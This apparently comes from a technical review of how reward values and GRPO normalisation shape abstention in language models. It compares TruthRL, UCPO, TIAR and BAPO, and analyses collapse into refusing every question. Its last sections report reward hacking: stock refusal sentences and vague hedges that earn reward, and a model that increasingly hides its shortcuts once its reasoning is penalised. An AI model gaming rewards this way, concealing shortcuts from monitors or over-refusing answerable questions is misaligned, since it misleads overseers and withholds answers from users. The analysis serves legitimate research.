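Jha and colleagues varied the reward for answering "I don't know" instead of the penalty for wrong answers. They trained Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, a small model from IBM, and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct on about 8,000 questions. The table shows the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions on MedMCQA.

| Abstention value | Break-even confidence | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
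|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Both models abstained more as the abstention value rose, but Granite went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining. Jha and colleagues suggest that Qwen, the larger model, is better calibrated, but its higher accuracy could explain the difference just as well. Granite was right 47% of the time before training. With an abstention value of 0.3, a model with that accuracy would average −0.06 by answering everything and 0.3 by answering nothing. Qwen was right 67.5% of the time when it had no option to abstain, and a model with that accuracy would average 0.35 by answering everything, which is more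 than it would get by always abstaining.

The study supports few finer conclusions. Its test set had only about 100 questions, so chance alone could shift a percentage by ten points in either direction. Qwen got fewer questions right after training at every abstention value, even when it never abstained. Jha and colleagues trained no model with a binary reward for comparison, so it is unclear whether the graded reward or some other part of the training caused the drop.

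On MATH, reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining raised Granite's accuracy from 46% to 66%, but the model never abstained, because it had almost never tried abstaining during training. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained the model to imitate correct answers, a random 30% of which they had replaced with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, this model got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%.

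They describe this as halving the errors for a loss of about ten points of accuracy, which is true relative to the untrained model. But compared with reinforcement learning alone, accuracy fell by 31 points and the error rate by only 8. Risk, the share of answered problems that the model got wrong, was also higher, at 43% against 34%. The two runs used different abstention values, but the most likely cause seems to be that the abstentions were placed at random, which teaches a model nothing about which problems are hard.

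### Why accuracy minus error rate cannot settle the matter

Wei and colleagues' main measure is accuracy minus error rate. For Qwen answering from memory, it rose from −42.0 with the binary reward to +5.7 with the three-level one, a gain of nearly 48 points. A model that answered no questions would score 0, so Qwen could have gained 42 of those points by learning only to abstain. Llama's rise from 4.5 to 25.6 with documents is better evidence, since answering no questions would have lowered its score.

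Any single score has to place an abstention somewhere between a correct answer and an error. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* points out that overall accuracy counts an abstention as an error, the error rate counts it as a correct answer, and the difference between them puts it halfway. This choice can decide which model scores higher. Wei and colleagues trained one model with an abstention reward of 0 and another with 0.5, and each did better on the score closest to its own reward. The first wins by 37.2 to 34.7 if abstentions count for nothing, and the second wins by about 51.6 to 49.2 if they count for half a correct answer.

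Accuracy on the answered questions can also mislead when models answer different shares of the questions. Suppose one model answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about, so the first isn't necessarily more reliable.

A hospital or business that knows how much harm an error does can still use a weighted score to choose between two finished models, because the score then measures what the organisation cares about. The score cannot show whether the graded reward improved the model's judgement about when to abstain. Testing that requires comparing models that answer the same share of questions.

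### Comparing models at the same coverage

The researchers behind *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* ran such a comparison:

1. They trained a model to abstain and recorded its coverage.
2. They had a comparison model answer every question and gave each answer a confidence score.
3. They kept the comparison model's highest-scoring answers until it had the same coverage and withheld the rest.
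4. They compared the error rates among the remaining answers.

The experiments used three models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and three sets of factual questions, which the models answered from memory. A separate model was trained for each of the nine combinations. One language model graded answers during training and another graded the test, so that a model could not raise its test score by exploiting the grader it was trained with. The test grader agreed with human labels on 91% of 300 sampled responses, and nearly all of its mistakes were correct answers that it rejected.

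At a fixed coverage c, a model can lower its risk in only two ways: it can answer better, or it can withhold more of the answers that would have been wrong. The researchers express this as

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

r₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. G_ans, the answering ability, is the number of wrong answers training corrected minus the number of correct answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis, the distinguishing ability, is the share of the withheld questions that the starting model got wrong.

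Of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would get about 398 wrong. After training with TruthRL's three-level reward, it answers 727 and abstains on 273. The original model had been wrong on about 235 of those 273, which leaves 163 errors. Training also corrected a net 45 answers, so 118 errors remain, a risk of 16.2%. Withholding the original model's 273 least confident answers instead would, with a good confidence score, remove about 237 errors and leave 161, a risk of 22.1%. The two methods are almost equally good at choosing what to withhold, so TruthRL's advantage comes entirely from the 45 corrected answers.

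Results were similar for the other combinations, although they depend on the confidence score. When the score was the average log-probability of the words in the model's answer, 59% of the withheld answers had been wrong. Asking the model whether its answer was true raised this to 75%. Semantic entropy, which samples ten more answers and measures how far their meanings disagree, was the best of the three scores at 84.6%, against 84.3% for TruthRL. TruthRL's answering ability was positive in all nine combinations and averaged 5.1%.

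The split adds up exactly, but it does not fully describe what the model learned. When the trained model abstains, it gives no answer to score, so the formula uses the starting model's answer instead. If training had made a question answerable and the model abstained anyway, the formula would still count the abstention as a good decision.

Since TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, the obvious comparison is with a model trained only to answer well. The researchers trained one with a binary reward of +1 and −1, then withheld its least confident answers. They measured confidence with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether an answer is correct. The table gives the average risk over the three question sets, at the same coverage as TruthRL with its default reward.

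| Model | TruthRL | Original model, doubtful answers withheld | Binary-trained model, doubtful answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.6% | 34.9% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 29.7% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.1% | 29.8% | 25.6% |
| Average | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

The researchers repeated the test with two other versions of TruthRL, with abstention rewards of −0.5 and +0.5. Across all three versions, the binary-trained model's mean risk was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Moving the threshold also changes the binary-trained model's coverage without new training, whereas retraining TruthRL with a different abstention reward hardly changed its coverage.

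The evidence that the binary-trained models are better is weaker than it looks from the totals. The 27 comparisons reuse the same nine binary-trained models, so they are not independent, and averaging over the three TruthRL versions leaves the binary-trained models with five wins out of nine. Nearly all of their advantage comes from Qwen3-8B, where they won all nine comparisons by an average of five points. On the other two models, they won 8 of 18, and their mean risk was 0.3 points higher. When semantic entropy replaced the probe, the overall advantage shrank to 0.2 points.

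The probe also gives the binary-trained model extra help, since it learns from labelled examples of correct and wrong answers. To check this, the researchers fitted a probe to the answers that TruthRL's version of Qwen3-8B gave when it did not abstain. The two methods then performed almost identically on TriviaQA. On the other two question sets, TruthRL with a probe was sometimes better at low coverage, and the binary-trained model was better close to TruthRL's own coverage. Neither method was consistently better once both had a probe, even though Qwen3-8B was the model on which the binary reward had done best.

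The two approaches seem about equally good at abstaining on short factual questions. This still counts against a common claim for graded rewards, that a model has to learn abstention during training because a binary reward destroys its information about which answers are likely to be wrong. Binary training does stop the model from saying "I don't know", but enough of that information remains for a small classifier to use. Confidence scores based on the model's own outputs often became less accurate after binary training, particularly for Llama, but the newly fitted classifier was largely unaffected.

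The experiment tested only abstention, so its result does not extend to every kind of graded reward. The models trained on AskBench work out what a user left unsaid and ask for it, which a threshold that withholds answers cannot do. A threshold could attach an uncertainty marker to doubtful answers, but the researchers did not test this against a model that learned to write its own. Withholding answers afterwards also requires a separate confidence estimator, which a model that abstains by itself does not need. The probe needs labelled answers and access to the model's internal state, which customers of a commercial model usually lack, and semantic entropy needs ten extra responses to every question.

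Graded rewards might help more in mathematics, where the model can learn to give up on a line of reasoning as well as to withhold its result. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this roughly by comparing their models on MATH with one trained to state its confidence. They withheld that model's answers when its stated confidence was below the break-even level for each penalty. At λ = 5, both methods happened to answer about 87% of the problems, and the risk was 6.0% for the graded reward and 6.7% for stated confidence. At λ = 1, with coverage of about 94% for both, the risk was 6.7% for the graded reward and 7.8% for stated confidence. The graded reward did better both times, but by far less than the fall in errors between λ = 0 and λ = 5 would suggest.

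### When a binary reward teaches abstention

Shi and colleagues found that a binary reward can even increase abstention when the training data includes unanswerable problems. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) studied four reasoning models with four to eight billion parameters. Many of their questions lacked a fact needed to answer them, such as a quantity removed from a school mathematics problem. Others rested on a false premise or asked about something nobody knows. Before the study's training, the reasoning models were worse at recognising such questions than at answering sound ones, and the gap was larger than in ordinary instruction-following models.

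The researchers trained each model by GRPO with three different rewards. The simplest gave credit only for accuracy. Another subtracted a penalty for length. The third, which they call SURE, subtracted a penalty for reasoning that continued after the model had first noticed that information was missing. If a response has n sentences and the model first mentions missing information in sentence k, the SURE reward is

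r = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

All three rewards made the models abstain more often on unanswerable questions. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by an average of 0.02 with the accuracy-only reward, 0.03 with SURE and 0.09 with the length penalty. The clearest benefit of SURE, the more detailed reward, was shorter reasoning. On unanswerable questions, models trained with SURE wrote 591 tokens on average, compared with 1,170 for models trained with the accuracy-only reward.

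The training data explain why these models avoided the hallucination tax, the loss of refusals that came from training only on answerable problems. About 60% of Tsvilodub and colleagues' training questions were unanswerable, and abstaining on those counted as correct. A model that could not tell the two kinds apart would therefore have received an average reward of about 0.6 by always abstaining and at most 0.4 by always answering. The prompt also warned that information might be missing. Accuracy on answerable questions barely fell, so the models evidently learned to tell most of the questions apart instead of abstaining on everything.

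A binary reward is therefore enough when the designers can label in advance the questions the model should abstain on. Like Shi and colleagues' mixture, it gives the model no reason to abstain on sound questions that are too hard. Whether the model should abstain on those depends on what it knows, which changes during training, so a fixed answer key cannot record the right behaviour. The test questions also came from the same two benchmarks as the training questions, so the experiment did not test how well the models spot missing information elsewhere.

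## How the training algorithm changes what the values do

GRPO divides the differences between rewards in a group by their standard deviation, which can cancel the gap a designer chose between reward values. The model may then learn a confidence threshold that differs from the break-even confidence those values imply.

### How normalisation erases the penalty

Suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1, an abstention 0 and an error −λ, and a group of eight responses contains seven abstentions and one answer. If the answer is right, the mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √7/8, so the answer has an advantage of √7, or about 2.65. If it is wrong, the mean is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8. λ cancels, so the advantage is −√7 whether the penalty is 1 or 100. The same cancellation occurs in any group with only two distinct reward values.

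If the model's chance of being right is p, the average advantage of that single answer is

p√7 − (1 − p)√7 = (2p − 1)√7

which is positive when p is above one half. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, derived this result for groups of any size. When answers are rare, training behaves as if the penalty were 1 and the threshold 1/2, whatever λ the designer wrote down. With λ = 4.5, the intended threshold is 0.82, so the update favours answering on questions where p lies between 0.5 and 0.82 and the designer wanted an abstention. Subtracting the mean without dividing would avoid this, because the average advantage would then be 7/8 of p − λ(1 − p), which changes sign at the intended threshold.

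The penalty matters again once a group contains all three outcomes. Suppose a group has six abstentions, one right answer and one wrong one. With λ = 1, the two answers have advantages of +2 and −2, which balance. With λ = 9, they have +0.66 and −2.63, and each abstention has +0.33, so the update shifts probability towards abstaining. On a question between the two thresholds, training therefore raises the answer rate when it is low and lowers it when it is high, until the model settles somewhere in between. Che and colleagues show that in large groups of size G the balance lies at an answer rate of the order of 1/G, so the group size helps to determine how often the model abstains. For groups of eight and λ = 4.5, the formula for the advantage gives a balance at about 20% answers if p is 0.6 and about 70% if p is 0.7, although the designer wanted the model to abstain every time in both cases.

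Normalisation also limits the effect of a harsher penalty when answers are more common. For a question with p = 0.3, raising λ from 1 to 50 makes the average reward for answering 87 times as negative. In one calculation by Che and colleagues, with groups of 256 and a 5% answer rate, the push away from answering only about doubled.

They tested these predictions by training a four-parameter switch between answering and abstaining on top of a frozen language model, using stored, pre-graded answers. When answers were rare, the push was the same for penalties of λ = 4 and λ = 9. The answer rate at which the penalty began to matter fell by a factor of 3.79 when the group size increased from 64 to 256, close to the predicted factor of 4. The result also fits He and colleagues' experiment, in which a model followed its confidence target only after they removed the division by the standard deviation.

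### Is a fixed middle reward unfair to doubt?

*UCPO* criticises GRPO for a different reason. It considers a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and a fixed value in between for a response that declares uncertainty. It argues that as a model improves, the advantage of an uncertain response turns negative, so training penalises honest doubt only because the rest of the group did well.

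Let u be the share of uncertain responses in a group, r their reward and q the accuracy of the other responses. The mean reward is ur + (1 − u)q. Before the division by the standard deviation, an uncertain response therefore has an advantage of

r − ur − (1 − u)q = (1 − u)(r − q)

This is positive when q is below r and negative when q is above it. For these reward values, r is also the break-even confidence, so the sign is what the designer intended. If r is 0.8 and the model gets a question right 90% of the time, answering gets a higher average reward than doubting, and training should discourage doubt on that question.

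Part of the complaint still holds, because q describes the other attempts rather than the one in which the model expressed doubt. Suppose that seven attempts reach the right answer, and in the eighth the model notices that its reasoning has gone wrong and declares uncertainty instead of giving a wrong answer. With r = 0.8, its reward is only 0.175 below the mean, while a wrong answer's reward would have been 0.875 below it. But in either case the group contains just two reward values, so dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the sensible expression of doubt the same advantage as the wrong answer, −2.65.

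The opposite problem arises on hard questions. If two of eight responses are uncertain and six are wrong, each uncertain response has an advantage of +1.73 for any positive r, so lowering r from 0.8 to 0.2 makes no difference. *UCPO* also shows that the combined push from all uncertain responses grows until they make up half the group, so at first their share grows faster as they become more common.

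Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct collapsed to 100% uncertain responses during training on mathematics when r was 0.5 or 0.8. Qwen3-8B, which was much better at the same problems, hardly ever expressed uncertainty. The reward partly explains the Llama result. The original model solved only about 19% of the test problems on average, and with r = 0.5, expressing uncertainty is the better choice on any problem that the model solves less than half the time. But the model also stopped answering problems that it could have solved or learned to solve, which is a drawback of rewarding uncertainty before the model has had time to improve.

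### UCPO's remedies

*UCPO* changes the advantages in two ways. It compares right and wrong answers only with each other, so uncertain responses no longer affect their advantages. It then gives each uncertain response the advantage of a right answer multiplied by a factor γ, which it recalculates for every group. If R, W and U are the shares of right, wrong and uncertain responses,

γ = W(1 − U)/(U + W) − RU/(R + W)

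The first term encourages doubt when errors are common and doubt is rare. The subtracted term discourages doubt when it is already common and the model's answers are often right. In a group with three right answers, three wrong ones and two uncertain responses, γ is +0.33. With one right answer, one wrong answer and six uncertain responses, it is −0.34, so training reduces doubt. (The paper states that γ is 0 when right, wrong and uncertain responses are equally common, but the formula gives 1/6.) The method skips groups that lack either a right or a wrong answer. For small groups, it also averages γ with the batch mean and stretches the result towards ±1.

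This prevents a collapse, but it gives up the break-even rule. When doubt is very rare, γ is close to 1 however accurate the model is, so training encourages some doubt on every question that passes the filter. This encouragement stops when γ reaches zero. Ignoring the adjustments for small groups, that happens at 72% uncertain responses if the model's answers to a question are right 10% of the time, at 44% if they are right half the time, and at 22% if they are right 90% of the time. A fixed reward of 0.5 would favour expressing doubt every time at 10% accuracy and never at 90%.

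The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests and two multiple-choice tests. The number before each slash is accuracy on the questions the model answered, and the number after it is an F1 score, which falls when the model answers wrongly or declines to answer too often.

| Model and task | Binary reward | Fixed 0.2 | Fixed 0.5 | Fixed 0.8 | *UCPO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 75.6 / 75.1 | 77.7 / 75.8 | 76.7 / 74.8 | 76.4 / 75.5 | 79.6 / 75.9 |
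| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 20.1 / 20.1 | 18.0 / 13.3 | 24.9 / 9.0 | 22.1 / 4.3 | 28.5 / 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | 73.5 / 73.0 | 74.2 / 73.3 | 77.0 / 72.6 | 76.3 / 73.8 | 79.7 / 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 49.3 / 49.3 | 51.0 / 51.0 | 56.6 / 45.3 | 55.7 / 44.7 | 58.6 / 43.1 |

The gain is clearest for Llama on mathematics, where the fixed rewards had failed. On the multiple-choice tests, UCPO made the answers more accurate but had the lowest F1 score of all the methods, because the models declined so many questions. Llama expressed uncertainty on 47% of them. A Qwen model trained with binary rewards correctly answered 46% of the questions that the UCPO-trained Qwen declined, compared with 73% of all questions. The declined questions were therefore harder than average, but nearly half of the withheld answers might have been correct.

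Removing the changing factor γ raised uncertainty to about 80% on both kinds of task, so γ prevents the model from abstaining too often. Across three Llama runs with different random seeds, accuracy on answered multiple-choice questions ranged from 57.6% to 59.0%, which suggests that training is stable.

A comparison at equal coverage was much less favourable. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* retrained the method on factual questions and reported an average risk of 32.0%. The original models had a risk of 24.6% at the same coverage when the answers they were least confident in, as measured by semantic entropy, were withheld. The retraining used groups of five responses instead of eight, which makes γ noisier, so the test may understate what the method can do. Still, it gives no evidence that the elaborate advantages teach a model to choose well when to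 abstain.

### Drift towards refusing everything

Normalisation can move the threshold, but a model can fail more drastically without it. Che and colleagues show that training with an error penalty can make a model refuse every question, even those it almost always answers correctly.

Their account begins with a model that answers with probability a. Training adjusts a score v, which can take any value and which determines a: the lower v is, the closer a is to 0. If m is the average reward for answering a question, the overall average is am, since abstaining earns 0. Raising v slightly changes this average by a(1 − a)m. The KL anchor pulls v back towards its starting value v₀, and its pull contains the same factor a(1 − a). With β as the weight of the anchor, the total force on v is

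a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and 0.00001 when it answers one time in 100,000. The anchor's part of the bracket grows as the model moves away from its starting point, but the factor in front of the bracket shrinks much faster. As a result, both the anchor and the reward signal that could have corrected the drift weaken.

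For a single question this would do little harm. The factor changes the speed of learning but not its direction, so v rises if answering is worthwhile and falls if it is not. Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate score for every question ends up close to Chow's rule. In the class of models they analysed, collapse requires three conditions. Answering every question must lose reward on average, the decisions on different questions must depend on a shared signal of limited range, and the model must be able to abstain during training.

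Suppose that λ is 4.5 and that four fifths of the questions are hard and one fifth are easy. The model gets hard questions right 25% of the time and easy ones 95% of the time. Answering a hard question then earns −3.1 on average and answering an easy one earns +0.7, so the overall average is about −2.4. A change that makes the model less likely to answer any question therefore raises the reward, even though the model also answers fewer easy questions. In theory the model could learn to tell the two kinds apart, but once it refuses nearly every question, it samples too few answers to learn from.

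The average reward starts below zero and climbs towards zero as the model stops answering, so the training curve looks like steady improvement. The usual anchor weights are too small to discourage total refusal. Developers typically set the weight, β, between 0.001 and 0.05, but in one of Che and colleagues' calculations, for a model that starts by answering 88% of questions, total refusal scores better than the starting behaviour whenever β is below about 0.12.

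Discarding uninformative groups does not help either. If the model answers one time in a thousand, more than 99% of groups of eight consist entirely of abstentions, so their advantages are all zero. Some training systems discard such groups and sample new ones, but Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the average reward signal per generated response unchanged. Each update becomes stronger but requires proportionally more generated text.

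### Collapse in live models

To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. For 80% of the questions, the model was right between 15% and 35% of the time, and for the other 20% it was right at least 90% of the time. They set the penalty so that the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeded 0.82. The first token of each response had to be one of two symbols, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so they could read the probability of answering directly from the model. They subtracted a mean from the rewards but did not divide by the standard deviation, so normalisation cannot have caused the results.

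On 500 held-out questions that the model knew well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was 0.00002 or less. The model had not forgotten the answers, since it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training when the researchers forced it to respond. At the end of training, the reward gradient on a fixed set of questions was 0 and the anchor's gradient was almost 0.

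In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions but left the anchor, the easy questions and the random draws unchanged. The median probability of answering the well-known questions then stayed at 1.000 at every check. The collapse therefore happened because losses on hard questions made the model stop answering easy ones, as the theory predicts.

A single run with the seven-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly, although the model had begun more cautiously, answering only about half of the questions it knew. It refused nearly everything for roughly 6,000 steps, then recovered somewhere between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still refused a good part of the questions it knew. The theory allows for this recovery because a tiny signal from the easy questions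 can slowly build up. Mohamadi and colleagues' λ = 10 model went through a similar phase on logic puzzles and recovered within a few hundred steps.

The experiment makes collapse unusually easy. The model had to decide whether to answer in its first token, before any reasoning, and the researchers deliberately chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose reward. They did not test the usual arrangement, where a model reasons first and then writes "I don't know" in its own words. Question sets on which answering everything loses reward are not rare, though. Che and colleagues point to AA-Omniscience, a public knowledge test that scores answers +1, 0 or −1, on which only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero when it launched in 2025.

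TruthRL, Wei and colleagues' three-level method, reduced errors without collapsing. Che and colleagues see no contradiction. TruthRL's penalty for a wrong answer is 1, so normalisation does not change its threshold, and answering every question loses reward only if the model is wrong more than half the time. Training questions that come with documents may well keep accuracy above 50%.

This explanation is incomplete, because TruthRL also avoided collapse on questions where average accuracy was below one half. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* uses PopQA, a question set mostly about obscure facts. When the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered the 37% of these questions on which it was most confident, it got about 53% of those wrong, so its accuracy on the full set was almost certainly below one half. After about 300 steps of training with TruthRL's default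 reward, the model still answered 20% of the questions and got 71% of those right. Those models wrote out their reasoning before abstaining, which may have given them better information than a single shared signal.

### Changing the abstention reward without changing behaviour

The same researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several different abstention rewards, keeping the reward at +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. An abstention reward of −1 gives a break-even confidence of 0, since abstaining then earns no more than being wrong. Rewards of −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0 raise it to 0.05, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. If the values controlled behaviour as designed, coverage would fall gradually as the abstention reward rose.

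Almost all of the fall in coverage, the share of questions a model answers, came when the abstention reward rose from −1 to −0.9. At −1 the models answered nearly every question. At −0.9 a model should abstain only if its chance of being right is below 5%, yet coverage dropped abruptly on all three question sets. Further increases in the reward changed coverage little, and not always in the expected direction. In the main experiments, coverage varied by less than five points between abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, it varied by about seven points, and the model answered more questions when abstaining earned more.

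Normalisation explains the abrupt drop more directly than Che and colleagues' vanishing gradients, the explanation cited in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. Their theory describes a drift towards answering nothing, but with an abstention reward of 0 these models still answered 51%, 20% and 73% of the questions on the three sets. With normalisation, in a group of five with four errors and one abstention, all the advantages are zero when abstaining earns −1, the same as an error. When abstaining earns more than that, the abstention has an advantage of +2 and each error −0.5, whether the reward is −0.9 or +0.5. Even a slight increase above −1 therefore creates the full incentive to abstain on questions that the model never gets right.

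The researchers did not test this explanation, and it cannot be complete. If one of the four answers is right, the abstention's advantage rises from −0.40 to +0.50 when its reward rises from −0.9 to 0, so the abstention value should still have some influence. How much probably depends on how common such groups are. Jha and colleagues' models did respond strongly to the abstention value on four-option medical questions, where even guessing is right a quarter of the time, so the answers in a group are less likely to all be wrong.

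### Adjusting the incentive to each question

Several methods use the responses in a group to estimate how hard a question is and adjust the incentive to abstain accordingly. In *TIAR*, the intended value of an abstention is 1 − 2q, where q is the share of attempts that were right, instead of the 0 in the three-level reward. However, putting this value into the reward makes the model learn less from a rare success. For example, if a group has one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, q is 1/6 and the abstention reward rises from 0 to 0.67. This raises the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, which lowers the advantage of the right answer from 2.12 to 1.54. In a trial with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this reward lowered accuracy by 0.76 points and raised the abstention score by only 0.15.

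*TIAR* therefore normalises the ordinary rewards first, then adds 1 − 2q to the advantage of each abstention. In the example, the advantage of each abstention rises from 0.71 to 1.37, while that of the right answer stays at 2.12. The addition strengthens the existing incentive but leaves the threshold at one half.

The measured benefit is small. On AbstentionBench, which tests whether models abstain from questions they should not answer, the method beat the plain three-level reward on only 17 of 31 question sets for Llama. The paper reports that the method had the best abstention score in five of six categories, but that count pools the results of two models and includes ties. Applying the adjustment at 0.3 times its full strength gave worse results than either omitting it or applying it in full, but with only one training run at each strength, it is unclear whether this is a real effect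 or chance. Training lasted only 20 steps on 656 questions.

*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is stricter with models that search documents over several turns. "I don't know" earns 0.5 if none of the eight attempts at the question is right, and nothing otherwise. Early in training, the researchers suspend this reward unless the abstention rate drops below 5%. Once accuracy on validation questions stops rising, they apply it to all questions except those where the attempts produce many different answers, because they take that variety as a sign that the model is still exploring.

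In a group without a right answer, any positive value would give the same advantages as 0.5, because the group contains only wrong answers and abstentions (apart from badly formatted responses). The effective threshold depends instead on the group size. If answers count only as right or wrong, a single abstention in a group of eight has a positive average advantage only when each attempt has less than about a 22% chance of being right. Larger groups would lower this figure because they are more likely to contain a right answer. Raising the reward would not make the model more cautious, and the same is true of TIAR, whose threshold is fixed at one half.

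Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four sets of questions that require combining several facts, and found that the conditions on the reward had large effects.

| Version | Correct | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.8% | 16.8% | 52.8% |
| No check for different answers | 43.3% | 20.4% | 52.0% |
| No check and no early suspension | 37.8% | 35.2% | 56.0% |
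| Fixed 0.5 for every abstention | 30.6% | 53.1% | 62.4% |

A model of the same size trained with right-or-wrong rewards got 45.1% right without abstaining. The full method kept nearly all of that accuracy, while training with a fixed reward for abstaining lost about a third of it. Among the timing rules, suspending the abstention reward early in training seems to matter most. This supports the concern that a model rewarded for abstaining too soon never learns to solve the harder questions. During training of a 14-billion-parameter version, the abstention rate fell from 20% to 5% over the first 60 steps and later rose above 25%, after the model had learned to search better.

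For the seven-billion-parameter model, accuracy on answered questions averaged about 58%, compared with 52% after binary training, and overall accuracy fell by about one point. The model chose reasonably well when to abstain, since a binary-trained model failed on about 77% of the questions it declined. Liu and colleagues did not compare the two models when they answered the same share of questions, so some of the six-point gain may come from answering fewer questions.

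## How a model can earn the reward without the intended behaviour

Training can also go wrong when the algorithm successfully finds the behaviour that earns the most reward, but that behaviour is not the one the designers intended. With the formula R(τ) = V(B(τ)), this can happen in two ways. In a labelling fault, the test B puts a response in the wrong category, for instance by counting a stock phrase as an admission of doubt. In a value fault, B classifies every response correctly, but the values V make an unwanted behaviour the best choice. Yang and colleagues cite a well-known value fault from a boat-racing game, where an agent earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area collecting the same items and never finished the race.

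Either fault in the reward can look like a training run that failed to reach the reward's optimum. One can tell the difference by comparing what the trained model earns with what the intended behaviour would have earned under the same reward. Che and colleagues' collapsed model earned 0 by refusing everything, while answering only the easy questions would have earned a positive average, so the fault lay in the training. If the trained model earns more than the intended behaviour would, the fault is in the reward, and reading a sample of responses shows whether the labels or the values are wrong.

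A bad reward can also go unnoticed when training fails to maximise it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models, which read images as well as text, on questions that they should either answer or refuse. In one stress test the reward was 5 for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", 1 for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a deduction for length. The policy that earns the most reward is to write that sentence every time. A larger model then classified the responses, counting needless refusals and generic answers as gaming. The share classified as gaming was 48% to 53% after GRPO and 67% to 68% after RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others. Yao and colleagues therefore call GRPO the safest choice when a reward is unreliable.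 But GRPO was the slowest to reach a high reward, so longer training might remove much of its advantage.

### Markers, hedges and questions without content

Under Guo and colleagues' final reward values, flagging every answer as uncertain would have earned nearly as much as the trained model's selective flagging. A model can therefore earn most of the reward for the uncertainty marker even if its flags are unrelated to whether its answers are correct. The share of wrong answers flagged minus the share of correct answers flagged is a better measure of selective flagging, because it is zero when a model flags indiscriminately, however often it does so.

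Repeated markers are a milder problem in this scheme because a second one earns nothing, although an update that favours the whole response also favours every marker in it. If the reward gave credit for each flagged step, repeating markers would directly increase it. Rewards for individual reasoning steps have this weakness, and Yang and colleagues cite work that identifies adding up step scores as a main cause of gaming. Scoring a solution by its lowest step score instead reduced the problem considerably. The equivalent for markers would be to give credit for a flag only once.

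Vague hedging can earn the reward when a language model judges whether a response expresses doubt. "Sources differ on some of these details" fits almost any factual question, so a lenient judge would credit it almost anywhere, though it would tell the reader nothing. A check for listed hedging words would be even easier to satisfy. Yao and colleagues tested a comparable keyword check by adding a reward for naming things visible in an image. Each image came with a list of about 19 items, and the credit grew with the square root of the share named, so naming a single item earned nearly a quarter of the maximum. Gaming rose at all four model sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. On questions about charts, they had a large vision model judge whether the claims matched the image, and gaming fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. This is weak evidence for model judges, because the task was different and they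 appear to have used the same judge model in both training and evaluation.

A model could exploit rewards for clarifying questions in a similar way, since AskBench's scheme gives the highest reward to a question that covers every missing detail. "Could you tell me everything relevant about the patient?" names no missing detail, but a judge might count it as covering them all. A cooperative simulated user might then supply everything, whereas a real patient may not know what is relevant. To prevent this, the judge would have to require that the question identify what is missing, much as Abstain-R1 rewards giving the right reason for an abstention.

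### Penalising what a model admits

Rewards can also make a model less likely to mention its shortcuts, meaning solutions that pass the check without doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning, using an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, language about shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

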